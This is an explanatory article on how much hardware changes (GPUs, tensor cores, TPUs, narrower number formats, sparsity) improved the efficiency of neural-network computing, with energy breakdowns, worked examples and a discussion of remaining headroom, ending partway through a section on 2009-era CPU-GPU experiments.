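# From CPUs to GPUs, Tensor Cores and TPUs: How Large the Efficiency Gains in AI Computing Were

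## The chips, the work they do and how efficiency is measured

Deep learning is the branch of AI that trains neural networks, large mathematical functions that a program adjusts until they fit a body of data. For years researchers ran these networks on CPUs, the processors that run ordinary software. Around 2012 they moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which were first built to draw images for video games. Hardware for multiplying matrices followed. Google has used its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) since 2015, and Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs for AI, has put tensor cores inside its chips since 2017. People commonly credit each move with making AI computing at least ten times more efficient.

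Claims about efficiency gains vary widely in what they measure and what they compare against, even within one company's announcements. Nvidia (2006) promised that GPU computing would solve complex problems "up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches", without specifying which approaches. For Rubin, its newest GPU, Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads or writes) per megawatt as its previous generation, which already had tensor cores. That comparison uses a single language model with inputs and outputs of a set length. For training, Nvidia compares the same two systems by the number of GPUs they need, and the factor drops to four.

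### Why neural networks multiply matrices

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function such as max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights 1, −1, 2 and 0.5, and the inputs are 2, 1, 0 and 3. The sum is 2 − 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is positive, so the neuron outputs 2.5.

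That took four multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. A layer with three such neurons that share the same four inputs takes 4 × 3 = 12. By convention, each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the layer takes 24 operations, plus three uses of max(0, x). If the weights are written as a matrix with three rows and four columns, the 12 multiply-accumulates are the multiplication of that matrix by the list of inputs. With five examples at once, the inputs also form a matrix, and the layer takes 60 multiply-accumulates.

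In larger layers, multiply-accumulates outnumber other operations by even more. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons needs a million multiply-accumulates per example and only a thousand uses of max(0, x). *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the six networks that made up most of Google's neural-network work in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each. A chip that does little besides fast multiply-accumulates can therefore speed up nearly all of the work. The products also don't depend on one another, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once, and it is known in advance which numbers will be multiplied together.

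Neural networks do this arithmetic in two phases, training and inference. In training, a program finds the weights by running examples through the network, measuring the error, working backwards through the layers to see how each weight contributed, and adjusting the weights slightly. It repeats this many times. Inference uses the finished network, for example when someone asks a chatbot a question or speaks to a phone. Google's paper *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) puts training time at days and a single inference at milliseconds. Someone is usually waiting for the result of an inference, so a chip that responds too slowly can be useless for the job even if it completes a lot of work per hour.

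Training and inference also strain different parts of a chip. Google built its first TPU for inference only and bought GPUs for training. In April 2026 it split the TPU line into a training chip with more computing throughput and an inference chip with more memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor), as Vahdat explained in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) advertises up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of the previous generation for large-scale training and up to 1.8 times for inference.

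### CPUs, GPUs, tensor cores and TPUs

A CPU has a few complex cores designed to finish any kind of task quickly. The Intel server chip in Google's data centres in 2015 had 18 cores. Much of the circuitry in such a core guesses which instruction comes next, reorders instructions to avoid delays, and keeps recently used data nearby. Google's engineers wrote that such features "consume transistors and energy to improve the average case". They help in a word processor or a database, where the next step depends on the last one, but matrix multiplication follows a fixed order and gains little from guessing.

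A GPU has many simple cores that do the same operation on many pieces of data at once. The first GPU that Nvidia offered for general computing, the GeForce 8800, had 128 cores. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia groups the cores into blocks, where one instruction drives many cores, each working on its own numbers. An ordinary GPU core completes one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, the chip's basic unit of time. A CPU still runs the overall program and sends the bulk arithmetic to the GPU.

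A tensor core is a unit inside an Nvidia GPU, next to the ordinary cores, that multiplies small matrices in one instruction. The first version took two matrices of four rows and four columns, multiplied them and added a third. The result has 16 entries and each needs four multiply-accumulates, which makes 64 per clock cycle against one for an ordinary core. Later versions handle larger matrices. (Google's engineers also call part of a TPU a "tensor core", which is a different thing.)

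A TPU is Google's chip for neural networks, built around a large matrix unit. In the first TPU, this unit was a grid of 256 × 256 cells that could perform 65,536 multiply-accumulates per cycle. The chip loads the weights into the grid and leaves them there. Inputs enter from one side and pass from cell to cell, and the running sums move through the grid with them, so one read from memory supplies a whole row of cells. Jouppi and colleagues chose this design, called a systolic array, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic does. Control circuitry filled 2% of the chip, a much smaller share than in a CPU or GPU. The first TPU couldn't fetch its own instructions, so a CPU in the same server sent them.

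Both GPUs and TPUs are accelerators, the general name for chips that take over neural-network work from the CPU.

### Timeline

- 2006–2007: Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its GPUs in the C language, in November 2006 and released it the following year. Before that, programmers had to work with tools meant largely for graphics.
- 2012: AlexNet, an image-recognition network that its makers trained on GPUs, won the field's best-known competition by a wide margin, and other researchers followed it onto GPUs.
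- 2013: Google's engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. They started work on a chip of their own, with the goal of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs.
- 2015: The first TPUs went to work in Google's data centres. Design, construction and deployment had taken 15 months.
- 2017: Nvidia brought out the first tensor cores in its Volta generation of GPUs.
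- 2026: Nvidia (2026) announced at the end of May that systems built on the Rubin GPU were going into full production. Google presented two eighth-generation TPUs in April, and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, added two more systems in November. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, its product page, still listed all four that month as coming soon, with the seventh generation, Ironwood, as the newest on general offer.

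The TPU came two years before the tensor core, and the two are parallel solutions rather than successive steps. Both reduce the excessive overhead of each multiply-accumulate on a processor with separate cores. Google built a new chip around one big matrix unit and left most other things out, while Nvidia added many small matrix units to its programmable GPU. Multiplying a tenfold gain from tensor cores by a tenfold gain from TPUs to get a hundredfold gain would be a mistake, because both gains come largely from reducing that overhead. Neither design has displaced the other. Google Cloud sells time on its own TPUs and also runs racks of Rubin GPUs, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

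### Number formats

Computers store numbers in formats with a fixed number of bits, and the choice of format affects speed as much as the choice of chip. FP32, the usual format for neural networks in the early 2010s, is a floating-point format. One of its 32 bits holds the sign, eight set the scale (where the point goes) and 23 hold the digits. FP16 has the same three parts in 16 bits. BF16 also has 16 bits, but it keeps FP32's full range of scales by storing fewer digits. INT8 holds only whole numbers and has 256 possible values. FP4 has four bits, and its positive values, before any rescaling, are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Pi rounds to 3.1415927 in FP32, 3.140625 in FP16 and 3 in FP4.

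Neural networks tolerate lower precision surprisingly well, inference more so than training, and narrow number formats save a lot of hardware. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. That takes 64 digit multiplications for two 8-bit numbers and 256 for two 16-bit numbers, so the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The first TPU's speed followed a similar pattern, falling to half when one of the two numbers had 16 bits and to a quarter when both did. Jouppi and colleagues cite a figure that an 8-bit integer multiplication takes one-sixth the energy and one-sixth the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Narrow numbers also take less memory, so the chip gets more of them per byte fetched.

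A current chip's speed depends heavily on the number format. Nvidia's specification for a single Rubin GPU lists 130 trillion operations per second in FP32, 4,000 trillion in BF16 and 35,000 trillion in FP4. FP4 is nearly 270 times as fast as FP32, but the shorter format accounts for only part of this difference, because the FP32 figure is for the ordinary cores and the other two are for the tensor cores. Nvidia also lists 50,000 trillion for FP4 inference, assuming the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. An old chip's FP32 speed and a new chip's FP4 speed therefore measure different kinds of operation.

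### Measures of efficiency

Peak performance is a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which can often be calculated by hand. The first TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate cells that could each perform two operations per cycle. At 700 million cycles per second, its peak was about 92 trillion operations per second (TOPS). TOPS often refers to integer operations, while floating-point performance is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

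Real programs run below a chip's peak speed, and the share of the peak they reach is called utilisation. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a range of 20% to 70% for training neural networks. Memory is a common cause of the shortfall, because the arithmetic units stand idle when weights arrive too slowly. The size of the loss depends on operational intensity, the number of operations a program does per byte it fetches. A program that handles one example at a time uses each weight once per fetch, while one that handles a batch of 200 uses it 200 times.

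Performance per watt is speed divided by power drawn. Since a watt is a joule per second, this equals operations per joule. The result depends on which components' power one counts. An accelerator sits in a server with a CPU that also draws power, and when Google's engineers left out the server's share, the advantage they calculated for the first TPU over a CPU more than doubled. The result also depends on whether one uses rated or measured power. The first TPU was rated at 75 watts but drew 40 when busy.

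Price-performance is the computing speed, or the total number of operations, that a dollar buys. This is probably what most people mean by "efficient", and it is the hardest of these measures to determine because large buyers negotiate prices in private. Epoch AI starts from a chip's release price where there is one, corrects it for inflation and spreads it over two years of use. For TPUs, it had to use Google's rental price and assume a 40% profit margin. Google's engineers could not publish what the company paid for chips, so they used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. Rental prices also change. According to Observer, Nvidia said that customers renewing leases on its older Hopper GPUs had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. At twice the rate, the same chip delivers half as many operations per dollar.

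These measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, chip A is an older design that works in FP32, and chip B is a newer one that works in FP16.

| | Chip A | Chip B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance (trillion operations per second) | 10 | 300 | 30× |
| Utilisation | 60% | 20% | |
| Measured speed (trillion operations per second) | 6 | 60 | 10× |
| Power | 300 W | 600 W | |
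| Performance per watt (billion operations per joule) | 20 | 100 | 5× |
| Price | $3,000 | $10,000 | |
| Price-performance (billion operations per second per dollar) | 2 | 6 | 3× |

Chip B is 30 times better than chip A on the specification sheet, 10 times better in measured speed and 3 times better in performance per dollar. All three figures are correct. The baseline can change the result just as much. If poorly optimised code had left chip A at 20% utilisation instead of 60%, the measured speedup would also have been 30 times, with no change to chip B.

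Doubling time, which summarises growth over many chips and years, is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant rate. Something that grows by a factor *g* in *t* years has a doubling time of *t* × log 2 ÷ log *g*, so a tenfold rise over five years means a doubling every 1.5 years. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.3 years for peak FP32 performance, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes 7.7 years. Doubling times can mislead when growth is uneven. If a new kind of chip brought a tenfold gain in a single year, that year would equal nearly eight years of ordinary progress, and a doubling time fitted to the whole period would misstate growth both in that year and in the years around it.

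## Where the gains come from and why some can be had only once

Heat limits how much work a chip can do, so a chip that spends less energy on each operation can do more of them per second. The energy goes to arithmetic, to handling instructions and to moving data. As a rough formula:

energy per operation = *I*/*n* + *A* + *M*

Here *I* is the overhead of one instruction, meaning the energy used to fetch it, decode it and collect the numbers it works on. *n* is how many operations the instruction covers, *A* is the energy of the arithmetic, and *M* is the energy of moving data to and from memory. GPUs and tensor cores raise *n*, Google's systolic array mainly lowers *M*, and using numbers with fewer bits lowers both *A* and *M*.

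The formula shows how a gain can be one-off. Suppose *I* is 20 times *A*, and ignore *M*. Raising *n* from 1 to 100 cuts the energy per operation from 21*A* to 1.2*A*, a factor of 17.5. Raising *n* from 100 to 10,000 cuts it by only another factor of 1.2, because almost no overhead is left to remove.

### Where a CPU's energy goes

Chip designers often start from a table by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford. His *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014) estimates how much energy basic operations use on a 45-nanometre chip. (The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have lower numbers.) *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip*, by the programmer V0XNIHILI, lists his figures for whole numbers. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and adding two 32-bit numbers takes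 0.1. Multiplying takes 0.2 picojoules for 8-bit numbers and 3.1 for 32-bit numbers.

A CPU instruction takes far more energy than the arithmetic it performs. In his slides *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), put one instruction on Arm's A15 processor at 250 picojoules and a 16-bit addition at 0.032. About 99.99% of the energy therefore goes to something other than the addition.

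That example overstates how inefficient CPUs are at neural networks, because few arithmetic operations take less energy than addition. A 32-bit multiplication takes roughly 100 times as much, though that would still be only about 1% of the total. Server CPUs also have vector instructions that operate on 16 or 32 numbers at once, so well-written matrix code wastes much less than 99.99% of the energy. How much a GPU gains over a CPU depends heavily on whether the CPU program uses vector instructions.

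Reading memory is the other large use of energy. Dally's slides give 5 picojoules for reading a 32-bit word from a small memory next to the arithmetic units, 50 for a large memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 for DRAM, the separate memory chips that hold most of a computer's data. Distance explains most of the difference. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*) explained that designers build a large on-chip memory out of small ones. Reading the small one takes 5 of the 50 picojoules, and the other 45 go to sending the address out and bringing the data back.

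A chip that fetched a number from DRAM for every 32-bit multiplication would spend about 200 times as much energy on the fetch as on the multiplication, so improving its processor would help little. According to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016), accelerators can improve energy efficiency by 10 to 1,000 times for some applications, but only where DRAM and the rest of the memory system stay mostly idle. In most CPU applications, memory uses more energy than the processor does, so even a processor that used no energy would improve efficiency by less than a factor of two. Matrix multiplication is an exception because a chip can use each number many times once it has fetched it.

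### Sharing one instruction among many operations

A GPU fetches and decodes an instruction once, then runs it on a whole group of cores. With 32 cores in a group, the fetching and decoding work per core is one thirty-second of what it would be if each core did its own. The GPU also leaves out the CPU's circuits for predicting which instruction comes next, so it never throws away work after a wrong prediction.

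Even so, a lot of overhead remains. By Dally's figures, an ordinary GPU instruction that does one FP16 multiply-accumulate uses 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic and 30 for fetching and decoding the instruction and collecting its operands. In the Singapore lecture he added that a CPU's overhead would be 100 times larger. His slides suggest a smaller gap, since their CPU figure of 250 picojoules is about eight times 30. That figure, however, comes from a newer manufacturing process and a modest processor.

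Nvidia reduced the overhead per operation by making each instruction do more arithmetic. It first added an instruction for a dot product, which multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the results. It then introduced the tensor core, which multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with one instruction. The overhead of each instruction stayed at 30 picojoules but was spread over more arithmetic. The last two columns below follow from Dally's figures, which he scaled to the 45-nanometre process.

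| Instruction | Multiply-accumulates | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per multiply-accumulate (pJ) | Gain from removing all overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-accumulate | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 | 21× |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9 | 6× |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication (first tensor core) | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 | 1.27× |

The first tensor core used about one-fourteenth as much energy per multiply-accumulate as an ordinary GPU instruction in the same number format. Reducing overhead, the energy spent on anything other than arithmetic, cannot produce another gain that large. A later tensor-core instruction for whole numbers spends 160 picojoules on arithmetic, and removing all its overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of at most 1.19. Dally puts the overhead of the GPUs Nvidia ships today at about 11%, so removing all of it would yield a factor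 of about 1.1.

Dally's slides list overheads of 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the arithmetic energy, but 22% and 16% only fit if they are percentages of the total energy. As percentages of the arithmetic energy, they would be 27% and 19%. Either way, when overhead is about 20% of the arithmetic energy, removing it improves efficiency by a factor of at most 1.2.

These are Nvidia's own figures, and they leave out the energy of memory reads other than fetching the operands. So this change must have improved the efficiency of a whole chip, including memory, by a factor of less than 14.

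### Passing data from cell to cell

Google's systolic array also spreads control over many operations, but its main technique is to use each number many times before returning to memory. In a 2 × 2 grid, for example, the cells might hold the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, with 5 and 6 as the inputs. Inputs move right through the grid, and running sums move down.

1. The input 5 enters the top left cell, which computes 5 × 1 = 5. The cell passes the sum 5 down and the input 5 to the right.
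2. The top right cell computes 5 × 2 = 10 and passes it down. Meanwhile the input 6 enters the bottom left cell, which computes 6 × 3 = 18, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23.
3. The input 6 moves on to the bottom right cell, which computes 6 × 4 = 24, adds the 10 from above and outputs 34.

The array has done four multiply-accumulates after reading only two inputs from memory, without storing any intermediate sums. New inputs can follow right behind the old ones, so every cell stays busy. In the first TPU's grid of 256 × 256 cells, each input was used in 256 multiply-accumulates.

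The saving is large because reading memory takes much more energy than 8-bit arithmetic. A read takes 5 picojoules, about 20 times the 0.23 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate in Horowitz's table. Spread over 256 uses, the read takes 0.02 picojoules per use, less than a tenth of the energy for the arithmetic. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, cites Horowitz's table as a key insight behind the TPU. According to Jouppi, the grid reuses data from memory and registers more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation by more than a factor of ten.

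Larger grids soon stop helping. Once a read uses a tenth as much energy as the arithmetic, doubling the grid's width saves at most 5%, and a larger grid is harder to fill. When Google designed its second TPU, simulations of one common type of network showed that a 256 × 256 grid would reach only 22% to 30% utilisation. Four 128 × 128 grids took up about the same area and reached 37% to 48%. Google chose the smaller grids, even though they reuse data less.

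Moving data has also come to use more energy relative to arithmetic since 2014. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) updated Horowitz's table from 45 to 7 nanometres. The average operation improved 2.6 times, according to a summary by the chip-design company Cadence. Adders improved 2.4 to 4.3 times and multipliers 2.1 to 3.2 times, but on-chip memory improved only 1.3 to 2.4 times and wires less than twice, according to kevins981's reading notes, *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021). DRAM improved most, by 6.3 times, because new packaging methods place it close to the processor. A design that keeps its data in one place therefore has a bigger advantage now than it would have had in 2014.

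### Narrower numbers

Horowitz's figures fit the rule that the energy a multiplier uses grows with the square of the number of bits. Multiplying 32-bit integers takes 15.5 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit ones, close to the 16 times that the rule predicts. Adding them takes only 3.3 times as much. For floating-point numbers, the rule applies to the bits that hold the number's digits. FP16 has 11 of these and BF16 has eight, counting a leading 1 that neither format stores, so a BF16 multiplier needs about half the circuitry (64 one-bit multiplications instead of 121).

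A whole chip gains less than the square rule suggests. Dally's slides include measurements of a small test chip from Nvidia's research group that could work with either 8-bit or 4-bit whole numbers. It did 39 trillion operations per second per watt with 8 bits and between 91 and 96 trillion with 4 bits. Halving the width therefore made it about 2.4 times as efficient, rather than the four times the rule predicts. One reason is that the chip adds products into a 24-bit running sum whichever input format it uses, even though multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives only an 8-bit product. Moving a number also takes energy in proportion to its bits, not to their square.

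Below 8 bits, number formats need extra techniques to stay accurate. NVFP4, the 4-bit format in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which fits the few available values to the range of that group. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 really uses 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia also clips outliers. If nearly all the numbers lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and a few reach 0.8, it can be better to round those few down to 0.2 and use all 16 available values for the narrower range. Dally said that with the best clipping point, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6.

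When asked in Singapore what comes after 4 bits, Dally said there was room to go "quite a bit" lower. He said even one bit isn't the limit, because arithmetic coding can store symbols in less than one bit each on average. Such coding saves memory and data movement, but a chip still has to decode the symbols into numbers before it can multiply them. Dally also conceded that going from FP32 to FP16 was "really easy" and that the step after FP4 will be harder.

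Moving from 32 bits to 4.5 cut the size of each number by a factor of about seven, and moving from 4.5 bits to a single bit would cut it by a factor of only 4.5. The gain from arithmetic would probably also be smaller than in earlier steps, because the running sums use a growing share of the energy.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Dally used these ingredients to break down a 1,000-fold gain in the inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU over about a decade. Merritt reported the factors in *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog. In the Singapore lecture, Dally extended the breakdown to Blackwell and a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years.

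| Source of gain | Up to Hopper (2023 talk) | Up to Blackwell (2026 lecture) |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× (implied) |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two chips sold as one GPU | none | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

The 2023 factors multiply to exactly 1,000. In the lecture, Dally gave no factor for complex instructions, but the others multiply to 384, so it would have to be about 13 to reach 5,000. That is close to his earlier figure of 12.5 and to the 14 implied by his energy figures for the first tensor core. An exact match with the 14 would be surprising, since it compares energy and the other two compare speed.

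For number formats, Dally said in the lecture that going from 32 to 16 bits gained a factor of four, going to 8 bits gained another four, and going to 4 bits "almost" another four. Those gains would multiply to nearly 64, but his total was 32. The total makes sense if the last step gained only about two, which would fit the test chip, where 4-bit arithmetic ran exactly twice as fast as 8-bit.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. After training a network, its developers set the two smallest of every four neighbouring weights to zero, then train it a little more so the others compensate. The GPU stores only the remaining weights and their positions, which it uses to pick out the matching inputs. It does half the multiplications, but Nvidia counts the skipped ones as if the GPU had done them. A network without this preparation gets no benefit.

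The thousandfold figure is therefore correct as Nvidia defines it, but much of it comes from changing what counts as an operation. An FP8 multiplication takes less work than an FP32 one, and a skipped multiplication takes almost none. Without number formats and sparsity, the 2023 breakdown leaves 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31 times in a decade, which is a doubling every two years. Excluding complex instructions as well leaves only the 2.5 times that came from the manufacturing process. For developers whose networks run well in FP8, the full factor of 16 from number formats is a real benefit. But the two largest factors, number formats and complex instructions, come from removing waste, which can't be done again. The manufacturing process, which chipmakers relied on for decades, is also running into physical limits, such as the heat that ever smaller and faster transistors can tolerate.

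The factor of two for Blackwell's pair of chips isn't an efficiency gain. Dally acknowledged this when he answered a question and corrected 5,000 to 2,500 "because it's two dies stuck together".

### The roofline model

Cheaper arithmetic only helps a program that has data to work on. The roofline model captures this in one line:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

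Bandwidth is in bytes per second and operational intensity in operations per byte, so their product is a speed in operations per second. The attainable speed, plotted against operational intensity, rises and then stays flat at the peak speed, like the outline of a roof.

A hypothetical chip can do at most 1,000 trillion operations per second, and its memory delivers 5 trillion bytes per second. It reaches its peak only if a program does at least 200 operations per byte read from memory. If each weight takes up one byte and the program handles one example at a time, each weight is used in one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, so the chip runs at 10 trillion operations per second, 1% of its peak. With a batch of 50 examples it runs at 500 trillion, and with 100 or more it reaches its peak. Doubling the number of tensor cores would not speed up any batch smaller than 100.

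Either arithmetic or memory bandwidth can limit the speed of a large language model. When a model reads a prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times, so arithmetic is the limit. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read every weight for each new token. Operators can batch many users' requests, but each user then waits longer. For a model with 20 billion weights, Dally's slides compare a Hopper GPU with an otherwise identical version that has ten times the memory bandwidth. The version with more bandwidth is 3.6 times as fast with large batches and 8.9 times as fast when each token has to arrive within 20 milliseconds. Ten times as much arithmetic capacity would have helped very little in the second case.

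Narrower numbers help on both parts of the roof. A 4-bit weight takes half the bytes of an 8-bit one, so the operational intensity doubles, and a program limited by memory runs twice as fast even if the arithmetic units are no better. Tensor cores raise only the flat part of the roof, so their theoretical gain can disappear in a program limited by memory, as most programs on the first TPU were.

An accelerator can also lose time waiting for the CPU to configure it for the next task, and neither may be doing useful work in the meantime. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) adds this limit to the model. The limit is the rate at which the CPU can configure the accelerator, multiplied by the number of operations the accelerator does per unit of configuration. Each additional setting makes an accelerator useful for more programs but also gives the CPU more to set, so flexibility can add delay even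 when the arithmetic is highly efficient. Compilers can hide some of this delay.

### The ceiling argument

In an online forum debate about how much more of this progress is possible, one commenter thought that less than a factor of ten remained. The commenter argued that the moves from CPU to GPU and from GPU to TPU both raised the same quantity, the fraction of a chip's transistors that do useful computation, which can't exceed 100%. CPUs waste transistors on finding parallel work in a sequence of instructions, and wide number formats waste them on unneeded digits.

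The other commenter mostly agreed and guessed that TPUs were within about a factor of four of the practical optimum for the work they do. Even so, this commenter expected roughly another tenfold gain on familiar tasks. It would come mainly from more specialised hardware, such as chips designed for one particular model, and would also have a limit.

Dally's figures support the ceiling argument for instructions. With overhead at 11%, redesigning the instructions can't improve efficiency by much more than 1.1 times. He also showed that the bulk of the energy in one of Nvidia's experimental deep-learning accelerators already went to arithmetic. If "the bulk" means more than half, eliminating all other energy use would improve efficiency by less than a factor of two.

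The argument is weaker for number formats, because nobody knows in advance how many bits are unnecessary. An engineer in 2012 who counted every bit of an FP32 multiplier as useful would have set the ceiling on gains far too low. Counting transistors is also an imperfect measure, because energy often limits a chip before area does, and a chip whose transistors all do useful work can still sit idle while it waits for data from memory.

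A chip for a single model could also gain the most by avoiding waits for memory. Its designers could build the weights into the circuits, so the chip never had to fetch them from DRAM at 640 picojoules a word. A tenfold gain seems plausible for a chatbot that writes one token at a time. The design wouldn't work for training, because the weights change at every step, and the chip would lose its value when a better model came out.

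Dally thinks such specialisation is usually a mistake. His example is DeepSeek V3, a language model that used a new form of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the others). A chip with the old form wired in could not have adapted to the new one. He prefers instructions that are complex enough to make overhead negligible and general enough for almost any network. Nvidia sells programmable chips, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the 11% figure suggests programmability now adds little overhead.

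He is also more optimistic than either commenter. His 2023 slides end by claiming that "several orders of magnitude" are left, though harder to get. One option they list is lowering the voltage. Energy grows with the square of voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts halves it, but at some point the chip becomes too slow. By 2026 he spoke of "a bunch of doublings", and NUS (2026), in its account of the lecture, quotes him as seeing "substantial room to do better" on energy. He did not break down future gains as he did past ones, so these remarks are hard to weigh against the ceiling argument.

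### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tested a similar idea on real chips to find out how much of an accelerator's improvement came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They divided each chip's actual improvement by the predicted improvement and called the result the chip specialisation return. A return of 1 means that the chip improved only as much as better transistors alone would have improved it.

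Chips for mining Bitcoin are the clearest case, because they compute only one fixed function. The best of them were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as Fuchs and Wentzlaff's baseline CPU. Most of the gain from specialisation came with moves to a new type of chip, such as the move to custom mining chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff called the effect of a new type of chip a "non-recurring boost". After the move to custom chips, performance improved by a further factor of almost 600, but better transistors contributed a factor of about 300 and better design a factor of only two.

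GPUs followed the same pattern in video games. Frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold between the 65-nanometre and 16-nanometre generations, while the specialisation return stayed between 1.0 and 1.6. Returns were higher for neural networks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found returns of up to six times within a few years on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. But the fastest designs had already stopped improving by this measure, and were ahead because they used more of the chip. In a later article for the blog Computer Architecture Today, they explained that there are only so many ways to map a computation onto a fixed number of transistors, and that designers can discover each one only once.

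They also projected how much further each kind of chip could go once transistors stopped improving. They expected performance to rise by another 2.1 to 3.4 times for neural networks on FPGAs and by 1.4 to 2.5 times for graphics on GPUs. These projections have held up less well than the general argument. By Dally's factors, the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers alone has since brought an eightfold gain on Nvidia's GPUs. This doesn't directly refute the FPGA projection, because GPUs are different chips, but it shows how a forecast based on existing designs can miss waste that engineers haven't yet learned to remove.

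Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that the 5-nanometre process would be the last. Chipmakers have since moved to 3 nanometres, a smaller step than it sounds. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, estimates that a 3-nanometre circuit takes up about a third less area than a 5-nanometre one and is slightly faster, but uses the same power.

The article also calculates the speedup that better transistors can give deep learning. It divides a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays elsewhere on the chip, and works out the speedup of each part separately. For a workload like a large language model, it assigns 64% of the time to arithmetic and 10% to other delays, leaving 26% for memory bandwidth. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres would make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and reduce the other delays somewhat,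 but it would leave the bandwidth unchanged, so the overall speedup is at most 2.9 times. Even if the arithmetic and the other delays took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1 ÷ 0.26, or 3.8 times.

Better design could bring further gains, according to the same article. It describes a specialised chip called Galileo that would use the old 12-nanometre process but outperform two Nvidia GPUs with tensor cores, the 7-nanometre A100 and the 5-nanometre H100. Much of the design concerns data movement. Small processors next to each part of the memory send data to where it will be used next, so the arithmetic units don't have to request it. Galileo exists only as a model, and simulated chips tend to do better than real ones. If the result holds up, GPUs with tensor cores still waste a fair amount of their potential, mostly in the *M* of the formula and not in the instruction overhead that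 tensor cores have already removed.

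## Experiments comparing CPUs and GPUs, 2009 to 2014

People who trained neural networks around 2010 wanted to know how much sooner a run would finish on a GPU. Three groups tested the same graphics card, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, against CPUs of the time and reported that it was 2.5, 40 and 72 times as fast. Much of the difference comes from how well each group's CPU program used the CPU.

### A GPU against a dual-core CPU

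Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines. These are single layers of neurons that learn patterns in unlabelled data, and researchers at the time stacked them to make deep networks. The test computer had a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU and a GTX 280 GPU with 240 simple cores. For the CPU tests, Raina and colleagues tried two highly optimised libraries for matrix arithmetic, both able to use several cores, and reported results for the faster one, Goto BLAS.

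The GPU's speed advantage grew with the size of the network. The GPU was 12.9 times as fast as both CPU cores together on a network with 0.6 million weights, and 72.6 times as fast on one with 45 million. For the largest network, the GPU processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took almost 35 hours. Raina and colleagues wanted to use tens of millions of examples, which would have taken the CPU weeks.

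They also tried a design in which small, overlapping patches of an image each feed a separate group of neurons. The GPU was only about 10 times as fast as the CPU on these networks, even though they had 28 and 54 million weights. Training them takes many multiplications of small matrices instead of a few large ones, and the small matrices are too small to use all 240 cores fully.

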